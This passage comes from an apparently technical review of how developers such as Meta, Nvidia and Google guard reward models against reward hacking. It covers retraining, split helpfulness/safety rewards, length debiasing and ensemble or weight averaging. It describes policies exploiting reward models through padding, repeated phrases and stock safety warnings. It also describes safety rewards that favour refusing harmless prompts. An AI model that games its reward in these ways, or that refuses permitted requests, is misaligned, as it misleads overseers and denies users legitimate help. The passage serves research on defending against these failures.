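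For some prompts, the annotators also improved the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback. This produced a three-way ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses, from best to worst. Comparing two responses can't expose a fault they share, but an editor can remove the fault from one of them, and comparing the edited version with the original then exposes it. The team doesn't give this as its motive.

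In the early rounds, the team found undesirable patterns in its training data, such as too many emojis and exclamation marks and an overly apologetic tone. It wrote rules to remove or modify such examples and limited how often phrases such as "I'm sorry" appeared. Models had written most of the data and a reward model had selected much of it, so one possible cause is a reward model that favoured emojis. The team doesn't say so and doesn't report how the reward model scored these examples. Unwanted habits in the data are weaker evidence of reward hacking than observed exploitation would be.

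### Nvidia's generators and reward models

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Nvidia used about 20,000 human-annotated examples in the whole alignment process and generated nearly all the other data. Half of the annotated examples were for supervised fine-tuning. Nvidia trained its reward model on the other half, a preference dataset called HelpSteer2. Meta had collected roughly 140 times as many comparisons for Llama 2.

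Nvidia changed the models that generated the data as the project went on. It started with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and used its output to align an early checkpoint of Nemotron-4, which was still in pretraining. The resulting model was better than Mixtral, so Nvidia used it to generate data for aligning a later checkpoint. For the preference pairs, Nvidia sampled responses from several intermediate models. It also built harder pairs from multiple responses by its best model.

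Nvidia changed the judge once, replacing an LLM judge with the Nemotron-4 reward model. Its account of the alignment process doesn't mention collecting a second round of human preferences or retraining the reward model. If that account is complete, a reward model trained once on 10,000 examples had to score better and better responses. Meta collected labels weekly to avoid this problem.

There is no clear sign that this did damage. Nvidia finished with three iterations of preference training based on the reward model's scores, and says the model kept improving. Scores in maths and general knowledge rose each time. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark that GPT-4 Turbo graded here, the model scored 8.21, 8.31 and 8.22 in turn. The drop after the third iteration is too small to count as evidence of overoptimisation.

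For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before it scores them. Nvidia trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning to match human judgements. The model gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranked the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, losing one point for each point of difference from the human scores and ranking. If people had scored two responses 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model answered 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1, it lost two points. It lost ten points for a badly formatted answer. The training data combined HelpSteer3, a public set of human votes on chatbot answers, and synthetic safety examples.

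Nvidia presents its choice of a generative reward model as a precaution, citing other researchers' findings that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones, "reducing the risk of reward hacking". Nvidia's own results show the reward model becoming more accurate on benchmarks as its training went on, but they don't test whether a policy could exploit it.

The company trained this reward model before training the policy against it, and describes no later update. The comparisons stayed current, though, because they were always between responses from the latest policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the reward model compared each with the next in a circle. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every possible pair. Each response appeared in two comparisons, once in each position, to reduce any bias towards the first or second response. A bad habit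 in some of the 16 might stand out, but if all 16 shared it, there would be no response without it to compare them with.

Nvidia did adjust the reward itself, after finding that responses could become much longer during training, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. It added a bonus for responses that were short compared with the others in their group, and a further bonus for the shortest one if its quality score was in roughly the top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Nvidia says that the growth was not reward hacking, because the reward model received only the final answers. The argument is sound to the extent that a reward model can't directly reward text it isn't given.

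Later Nvidia releases kept the same approach. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused Nemotron 3 Nano's preference dataset and built its reward model on the same Qwen model, but it compared all pairs of responses to a prompt. According to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*, Nvidia also released the generative reward model it used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Outside researchers could therefore freeze that reward model and measure how it handles responses from newer policies.

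Nvidia has linked less reward hacking to a different change, training on all tasks at once instead of in stages as it did before. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, describes the new method as "less prone to reward hacking." It supports the method with benchmark scores that rise during training, but these don't measure reward hacking. Nemotron 3 Nano still had a separate stage for human preferences, between two stages with verifiable rewards, so the claim is little evidence of how well its preference reward model resisted hacking.

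| Model | Human preference labels | Reward model | What the developer renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches | Retrained as the data grew | Labels, reward models and policy |
| Llama 3 | New labels in each of six rounds | Trained on all labels available in each round | Labels, reward models and policy |
| Nemotron-4 340B | About 10,000 examples | Trained on HelpSteer2, no retraining described | Data generators, synthetic pairs and policy |
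| Nemotron 3 Nano | HelpSteer3 and public votes | Trained before the policy stage, no retraining described | Policy and the responses under comparison |

A developer can also train a reward model on responses from several stages of the policy at once. For Qwen2.5, the Qwen team sampled responses from checkpoints at different stages of training. This makes the reward model's training data more varied, but the data can't include responses from versions of the policy that don't exist yet.

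### What new labels can repair

Consider again a phrase that makes a reward model score a response far too highly. New labels can correct the error if annotators see the phrase and mark it down. But the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a pair gives information about the phrase only when one response contains it and the other doesn't. If a share p of the policy's responses contain the phrase, and annotators compare two at random, the share of useful pairs is

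2p(1 − p)

About 2% of pairs are useful when 1% of responses contain the phrase, 50% when half do, and about 2% again when 99% do. A developer who waits until nearly all responses contain the exploit will therefore learn almost nothing about it, even after collecting many labels.

Meta's practice of sampling from both the new version and its predecessor helps here. If 1% of the old version's responses and 99% of the new version's contain the phrase, then about 98% of the pairs with one response from each version are useful. Meta adopted the practice for other reasons, but it may have been one of the better defences in the cycle.

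New labels don't correct an error that the annotators share. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators prefer a padded answer to an equally good concise one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the padded answer's score should then be higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A million more labels from similar annotators would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the difference, so the policy would still be rewarded for padding. Touvron and colleagues saw a mild case in their human evaluation of Llama 2. On some factual questions, Llama 2 and the model it was compared with both answered correctly, and evaluators preferred Llama 2's answer because of its style.

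The problem is worse if a model supplies the new labels. Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other without outside evidence, both can settle on the same shortcuts. They cite work in which self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and conclude that human preference data from outside the loop is still necessary. If they are right, Nemotron-4's synthetic pairs could make the policy fit the reward model's judgements more closely, but couldn't show where those judgements differed from people's.

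### Experiments with retrained reward models

Neither Meta nor Nvidia compares a policy trained against an updated reward model with one trained against a frozen one when describing these cycles. The best evidence comes from a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human annotators. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the large reward model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a small proxy reward model, then optimised a policy against it with PPO.

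With the first round's reward model, the policy's true score, as measured by the large model, collapsed to below zero once the policy's divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. After four rounds of updates, the score stayed positive even at that divergence. This was also true when the researchers trained the last reward model on only the newest 1,000 instructions. That model had no more data than the first one, so a larger dataset can't explain the improvement.

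Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats, which supports Meta's decision to keep its old batches. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method tested.

Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable method. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. This makes Meta's practice of restarting Llama 2 from the base model look prudent. Nemotron-4's last three iterations each continued from the one before, but with a different training algorithm, so the result may not apply to it.

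The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the proxies. The same large model supplied the labels and defined the true score, so Wolf and colleagues tested retraining only without annotator errors.

A better reward model can also raise the policy's peak without preventing a later decline. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained against 4-billion-parameter generative reward models, used as judges either off the shelf or after further training for that role. It rates the policies by Elo, based on wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. When the judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained against the improved judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. When the judges answered directly, the policy trained against the improved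 judge led throughout and peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the other policy. The judges stayed fixed during policy training, so a developer who had improved the reasoning judge once would still have needed to stop early or update it again to avoid the decline.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to repair a reward model after a policy exploited it. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, an external benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every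 story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The researchers listed the habits they had found in the counselling replies and built about 15,000 new preference pairs, each with a preferred reply that had none of these habits and a rejected reply that had at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward climbed, and most of the habits they now found were new.

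This is the most direct evidence that a policy can shift to other flaws after a developer fixes the known ones. It is a harsher test than Meta's cycle in one respect, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. A reply also needed a high score from the original reward model to qualify as a winner, so the new data may have reinforced that model's other mistakes. Human annotators comparing new responses could have penalized faults that nobody had listed.

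Baldo and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 of the policy's responses, looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add a penalty for one of them. An LLM judge then checked each new response and deducted 0.5 for every penalty that applied. In counselling, the average MindEval score late in training was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without penalties. In creative writing, the average on a different benchmark was 60.8, compared with 56.0. Much of the counselling gain came from MindEval's rating for sounding natural and avoiding repeated phrases, which rose by 1.14, while clinical accuracy and competence rose by only 0.19.

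## Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Retraining a reward model corrects flaws after a policy has found them. A developer can also divide the reward between several scores, so that a flaw in one is not enough to earn a high reward. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues explain that the two aims sometimes conflict and that one reward model may struggle to judge both. They do not describe the split as a precaution against reward hacking or report having seen a policy exploit a single reward model.

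### The case for two models

Detailed instructions for making a bomb would be helpful to the person who asked for them, but unsafe. Meta gave its annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers and then picked the safer of two responses. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In 18% of the remaining pairs, only the preferred response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

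Each model's training mixture also included some data about the other aim, and Meta tested both models on both kinds of pairs:

| Test pairs | Reward model | Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs (%) | Accuracy on all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6 | 56.2 |

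Each model did best on its own kind of pair. The helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind on safety pairs, but the safety model was 7.0 points behind on helpfulness pairs. Touvron and colleagues suggest that tension between helpfulness and safety may explain why each model did better on its own kind. A simpler explanation is that models usually do best on the kind of data they have seen most. Meta would have had to compare both models with a third trained on all the pairs to distinguish between these explanations, and it published no such comparison.

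Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran this comparison on small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, some on helpfulness pairs, some on harmlessness pairs and some on both. The models trained on both often did worse than the single-objective models. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the models trained on both got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

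That standard is harsh because when two specialists disagree about a pair, one of them must be right. The plain accuracies were closer, averaging 50.3% for the mixed models and 51.3% for the helpfulness specialists over the 17 helpfulness tasks. The mixed models also shared the helpfulness specialists' weaknesses. In one set of pairs, the worse response looked helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked. The harmlessness specialists chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpfulness specialists 23% and the mixed models 21%. A second reward model can therefore catch mistakes that a mixed one makes, although these models are far smaller than Meta's and the experiment didn't train any policies.

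### Giving the safety score a fixed scale

Meta wanted to reject responses whose safety score fell below a fixed value. This requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which the pairwise loss alone doesn't ensure. Meta added an auxiliary term to the safety model's loss to train it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Touvron and colleagues don't give the term's formula.

The auxiliary loss raised recall, the share of unsafe responses that the reward model catches, from 73.0% to 90.4% at a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so most of the benefit came from shifting scores along the scale rather than from ranking responses better.

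### How Llama 2 combined the two scores

PPO needs a single reward for each response. Meta used a switch, where R_s is the safety score and R_h is the helpfulness score:

R_c = R_s if the prompt is tagged as risky or R_s < 0.15

R_c = R_h otherwise

Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw out unsafe responses. It passed the chosen score through the logit function, log(x/(1 − x)), which converts scores between 0 and 1 to a scale with no upper or lower limit. It then whitened the results, which normally means shifting and rescaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Touvron and colleagues say that whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

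Take an untagged prompt and a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90. If its safety score is 0.10, the safety score applies and the logit is −2.20. If its safety score is 0.60, the helpfulness score applies and the logit is +2.20. The table adds some other invented cases:

| Prompt tagged as risky? | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Score that applies | Logit before whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
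| No | 0.90 | 0.10 | Safety | −2.20 |
| No | 0.90 | 0.16 | Helpfulness | +2.20 |
| No | 0.90 | 0.60 | Helpfulness | +2.20 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.14 | Safety | −1.82 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.60 | Helpfulness | −2.94 |
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | Safety | +0.41 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | Safety | +2.94 |

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. For every 100 unsafe responses, 55 scored below the threshold, as did about 7 safe ones. A threshold of 0.5 would have missed only about 10 of the 100 unsafe responses instead of 45, but it would presumably have flagged more safe ones too.

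The threshold matters only for prompts that Meta has not tagged as risky, because the safety score always applies to tagged prompts. The rates above may not hold for untagged prompts, because the safety test set consists of prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, which Meta would presumably have tagged. Meta gives no precision or recall for untagged prompts.

One of Meta's examples shows how much the reward depends on the tag. A user asked how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and the response explained the steps. It scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, just above the threshold. If the prompt were tagged, the safety score would be used, giving a logit of −1.32. Without a tag, the helpfulness score would give +3.89, and training would push the policy towards answers like this. Touvron and colleagues chose the example to show the two models disagreeing, and they say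 they trained the final Llama 2 models not to give similar unsafe answers. They don't say how they tagged prompts or how many risky ones they missed.

### What a policy could exploit

Touvron and colleagues don't test whether a policy could exploit the switch, so the following is analysis based on the formula.

The switch prevents a policy from making up for an unsafe answer by being very helpful. If Meta had averaged the two logits, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.98 and a safety score of 0.10 would have received +0.85. Under the switch it receives −2.20, however helpful it is. The policy also can't exploit flaws in the helpfulness model on tagged prompts, because that model's score doesn't count there. Padding, for example, wouldn't increase the reward on those prompts unless it also raised the safety score.

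On untagged prompts, padding a response works as well as it would with a single reward model, provided the safety score meets the threshold. The reward also jumps at the threshold. For a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 increases the logit from −1.82 to +2.20, while raising it from 0.16 to 0.99 adds nothing. If a stock warning at the end of a dangerous answer raised the safety score above the threshold, training would strongly reward adding the warning but give no further reward for removing the danger.

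For very unhelpful responses, the cliff is reversed, and a lower safety score can bring a higher reward. In the table, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets more reward with a safety score of 0.14 than with one of 0.60. This is probably a minor problem, because the policy can gain much more by giving helpful responses.

The more serious risk is on tagged prompts, where a useful answer earns no reward unless the safety model rewards it. Refusing may be the easiest way to get a high safety score. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness specialists chose correctly on 98.7% of the test items where the model should refuse, but on only 5.8% of those where it should answer a request that merely sounded dangerous. Meta's safety model was trained on some helpfulness data and may have been less extreme. But if it had a similar bias, a policy could earn a high reward by refusing every tagged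 prompt, including the harmless ones.

Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2 became more cautious as they added safety data, even when answering a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Using a classifier to detect refusals, they found that the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words. These refusals are an observed side effect of safety training, but they aren't evidence of reward hacking, because the experiment varied the amount of safety data without changing the switch between reward models, and Meta didn't publish the rewards that the wrong refusals received.

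Meta also compared two checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and one trained without them. The checkpoint trained with adversarial prompts had higher safety scores and about the same helpfulness scores. But both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and a policy that had learned to exploit those models could produce the same result.

### Later ways of combining the scores

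Several papers from 2025 and 2026 change the reward so that refusing is no longer an easy way to earn it. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards refusals of malicious requests and penalises refusals of harmless ones. For harmless requests, it also gives a separate helpfulness reward, but only to answers of above-average quality.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) uses both scores to compute the reward on every safety-related prompt. Unsafe content earns zero however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful response earns little. The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as offering a safe alternative, so the policy can earn more than a flat refusal would, without giving a dangerous answer.

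Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores between 0 and 1 keeps a helpful but unsafe answer from winning only if its safety score is close to zero. In Llama 2's examples, the Ponzi scheme answer would score 0.98 × 0.21, or about 0.21. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, so its product would be only 0.19. Under Llama 2's switch, with both prompts tagged, only the safety scores would count, and the refusal would win easily, 0.95 to 0.21.

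*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) splits the reward by prompt. A moderation tool scores responses to harmful prompts by how harmful they are, and a general preference reward model scores responses to harmless or ambiguous prompts. This gave a better trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals than using the preference reward model for every prompt. The result supports splitting the reward more directly than anything in *Llama 2*, although it concerns the trained policy's behaviour and doesn't isolate reward hacking.

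Extra reward terms can create new weaknesses. For harmful prompts, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) multiplies two scores. The first rates the safety of the model's whole reasoning, and the second is higher the earlier the reasoning shows awareness of the danger. A policy might learn to raise the second score by opening with a stock sentence about safety, regardless of the reasoning that follows. Multiplying by the first score limits the reward for doing this. For benign prompts, the method uses a different reward model, based on whether the response is a refusal.

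Not all open-weight developers have split the reward as Llama 2 did. Meta itself trained a single reward model for Llama 3, "covering different capabilities". About 82% of the comparisons were general English, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. Meta doesn't explain the change in its description of this reward model. One possible reason is that Meta used the reward model to select responses, not to run PPO, so it had less need for a finely balanced reward. Nvidia also used a single preference reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano in 2025, and mixed synthetic safety examples into its training data.

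### Nemotron-4's five scores

For Nemotron-4, Nvidia trained a single reward model that scores each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum can combine the five scores into one reward. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* presents this design as better at separating real helpfulness from "irrelevant artifacts", such as the length of a response. This comes close to a stated precaution against padding, but the report gives no figures comparing the model's length bias with that of other kinds of reward model.

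*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on all five attributes, and the reward model learned to predict these ratings rather than which response people would prefer. The annotators judged verbosity against what the prompt called for, so two responses of the same length could get different verbosity ratings.

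Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a reward model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to tell length and quality apart. The extra score doesn't guarantee this, because padded answers will still get higher helpfulness scores if the annotators prefer them. But it does let developers control how much verbosity counts.

Wang, Dong and colleagues used that control in two ways. When they tested their 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, they gave verbosity a weight of −0.4. When they trained policies, they left out verbosity and complexity altogether:

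reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose padding an answer raises its verbosity score from 1 to 3 and its helpfulness score by 0.2, and changes nothing else. The answer's overall reward would fall by 0.67 with the RewardBench weights but rise by 0.13 with the policy training weights, so training would still slightly favor padding. A negative weight on verbosity would remove that incentive, but if it were too large, it could make the policy's answers too short.

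The researchers searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench. The Nemotron-4 reward model's 92.0% accuracy on that benchmark therefore partly reflects tuning to it, which may help explain why the model did so much worse on the other benchmarks in the Qwen team's comparison.

The annotators may have done as much as the separate verbosity score to keep length from affecting the reward. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, compared with 0.26 in Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer dataset, so a reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone might also have given long answers little advantage. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so each score offers little protection against mistakes in the other.

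When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a Llama 3 70B policy with PPO, its average response length fell from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. Training against the reward didn't cause padding here, but the run lasted only 64 steps, and they didn't train a second policy against an ordinary pairwise reward model for comparison. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.96 to 8.13, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspected that the TruthfulQA score fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. Without the reward curve, readers can't tell whether the policy was also exploiting the reward model.

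None of the five scores measures safety, although annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe. The Nemotron-4 reward model still chose the correct response in 91.5% of RewardBench's safety pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that helpful responses also tend to be safe. A reward model can evidently rank many safety pairs correctly without a separate safety score, but this doesn't show how accurate it would be against a policy trained to exploit it.

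### Removing length from the quality score

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) goes further than adding a verbosity score by giving the reward model two outputs. The loss pushes one to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy only on the other, which serves as the quality score.

On pairs where people preferred the shorter response, an ordinary reward model was right only 39.3% of the time, worse than guessing. ODIN raised this to 45.4%, but accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response fell from 86.8% to 82.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Choosing between the two by overall accuracy would therefore have favoured the reward model with the stronger length bias.

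Chen and colleagues also trained policies with 7 billion parameters against both kinds of reward model. They compared policies with similar average response lengths to keep length from influencing the judgments. Both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the policies trained with ODIN, even though training with the ordinary reward model included an explicit penalty on long responses. The students' preference grew stronger as the responses got longer.

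## Averaged and larger reward models

*ODIN* removes a known flaw, the extra reward for longer responses. Averaging the scores of several reward models can also reduce errors that nobody has identified. If the models make different errors, an inflated score from one of them has less effect on the average.

### Scores, reward models and policies

Averaging can mean three procedures. In an ensemble, several reward models score each response, and the policy receives the average of their scores. In weight averaging, the developer averages the reward models' parameters to produce a single model, which alone scores responses. The developer can also average the weights of several trained policies, which leaves the reward unchanged.

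For Llama 3, Meta's Llama Team averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It did this at the reward modelling, fine-tuning and DPO stages. The team doesn't name reward hacking as a reason for averaging.

*Gemma 2* describes averaging only policies, which the Gemma Team produced by running its training pipeline with different hyperparameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes training policies partly with "weight averaged reward models", which were themselves trained on human feedback. The team used improved versions of two published methods, WARM for averaging reward models and WARP for averaging policies. The report's account of this training doesn't give the number of reward models, explain the improvements or mention reward hacking.

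| Model | Averages reward model scores | Averages reward model weights | Averages policy weights | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Not described | Yes | Yes | None related to reward hacking |
| Gemma 2 | Not described | Not described | Yes | Better overall performance |
| Gemma 3 | Not described | Yes | Yes | None related to reward hacking |

The Gemma Team may well have adopted WARM to guard against reward hacking, since the paper that introduced WARM presents it as a defence against it. But this is an inference from a citation, which is weaker evidence than a stated precaution.

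None of the three reports describes an ensemble, probably because ensembles take more compute to run. A developer with an ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response during training. With weight averaging, the developer still trains five models but runs only the averaged one.

Averaging policies is the least direct defence. If only one of the policies has learned to use a phrase that the reward model overrates, merging it with the others may make the phrase less frequent. But if all the policies were trained against the same reward model, they may all have learned the phrase, and merging them would probably preserve it.

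### Why averaging helps, and why shared errors survive

Suppose that M reward models score the same response. Each score has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two reward models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

(1/M²) × [Mv + M(M − 1)ρv] = ρv + (1 − ρ)v/M

If four reward models each have error variance v and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average is 0.5v + 0.125v, or 0.625v. It would be 0.25v if the errors were uncorrelated and 0.925v if the correlation were 0.9. Adding more reward models shrinks only the second term, so at a correlation of 0.5 the variance can't fall below 0.5v, however many are averaged.

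In the simple noise model from the first section, averaging four reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would raise the share of the proxy gain that is real from 50% to about 62%. Averaging more models could not raise it above 67%.

The developer can also combine the scores more cautiously, by taking the median or the lowest, or by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean to penalise disagreement. Take a response that deserves a score of 0, and five reward models that either get it right or overrate it by 2:

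| Reward models that overrate the response | Mean | Median | Lowest | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| All five | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only one reward model is wrong, averaging reduces the error, and the other rules remove it or turn it into a penalty. But if all five give the same inflated score, every rule returns that score, and the lack of disagreement makes it look reliable.

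Training makes this worse because it pushes the policy toward responses with a high combined score. Exploiting an error that all the reward models share raises that score much more than exploiting an error in only one, so the policy will tend to find the shared errors.

The formula applies to averaged scores. It is only suggestive for averaged weights, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the merged network's score generally differs from the average of the separate networks' scores. The two are close when the networks have similar weights.

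### What ensembles fixed and what they missed

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on preference data, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. They built some ensembles from five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and others from five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

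The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 candidates, they chose different responses more than half the time. Reward models gave higher scores to each other's selections when they shared pretraining. Shared pretraining raises ρ in the formula, and testing accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't detect this.

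In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, selections by a single reward model of the largest size beat the supervised fine-tuned model's output 85.3% of the time. Ensembles with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining reached 90%. A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, judged these comparisons. The mean, the median and the other rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

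Eisenstein and colleagues observed exploitation under PPO, where the larger reward model's score often fell while the training reward rose. This was clearest with single reward models, but it also happened in many cases with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it happened only with the smallest reward models. The researchers then repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data, and found more cases in which quality declined. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can also share their errors, and so miss some of the decline.

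Ensembles also failed to prevent several specific habits:

- When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers ended up as lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and these were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the source text also doubled. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to that length.
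- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

The individual members of the ensembles also rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores couldn't cancel them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members' scores differ usefully on borderline responses, but that the members may all extrapolate the same way far from their training data. That would explain the lists, which the preference data didn't favour. More careful labelling of the original pairs might not have prevented them.

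### WARM

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, proposed weight averaging as a less compute-intensive alternative to ensembles. It was meant to address distribution shift during training and inconsistent preference labels. Labels can be inconsistent because annotators who are tired or unsure may fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points or politeness. The paper cites OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, in which annotators agreed only 72.6% of the time.

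The method fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model, using the same preference data, and then averages their final weights. The runs differ in the order of the data and slightly in learning rate and dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step). They can also start from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run. Averaging works only because the runs share their pretraining, which keeps their weights compatible. An average of networks that were each trained from scratch would not be as accurate as the individual networks.

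A simplified calculation shows how weight averaging might do more than imitate an ensemble. Suppose a reward model has two layers and learns to use a given feature of the text with probability p. In a large ensemble, the feature's influence is proportional to p. After weight averaging, it is proportional to p², because both layers must have learned the feature. If 90% of runs learn a feature and 20% learn a quirk, the ensemble gives the feature 4.5 times as much influence as the quirk, while weight averaging gives it about 20 times as much. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods.

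Ramé and colleagues checked this by swapping 25% of the training labels. The merged reward model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did, as the calculation predicts. It was also more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, but the gain was small for the pair of reward models they plotted, with every accuracy between about 70.8% and 71.6%.

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. A large Google language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people. The team used reinforcement learning to train policies against small reward models, and tracked a control score from a larger, separately pretrained reward model. With a single reward model, the control score rose and then collapsed. Merging two or six reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Merging ten delayed it further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra reward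 models were individually less accurate.

The best policy was trained against six merged reward models for 3,500 steps. PaLM-L preferred its summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 99.8% of the time, and to those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that merging helped, since the reward models had the same size and training data. But PaLM-L both labelled the data and judged the results, so the win rates measure how often PaLM-L preferred each policy's summaries. No people compared them. To save compute, the team limited its ensembles to two reward models. Two merged reward models did better than an ensemble of two, but the paper doesn't compare six merged models with an ensemble of six.

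*Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles worked best when their members had different pretraining. Weight averaging requires shared pretraining, which makes the reward models' errors more alike. Starting from different fine-tuning checkpoints adds some variety, but those checkpoints all come from the same pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, the merged one probably will too.

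### A bias that merging didn't remove

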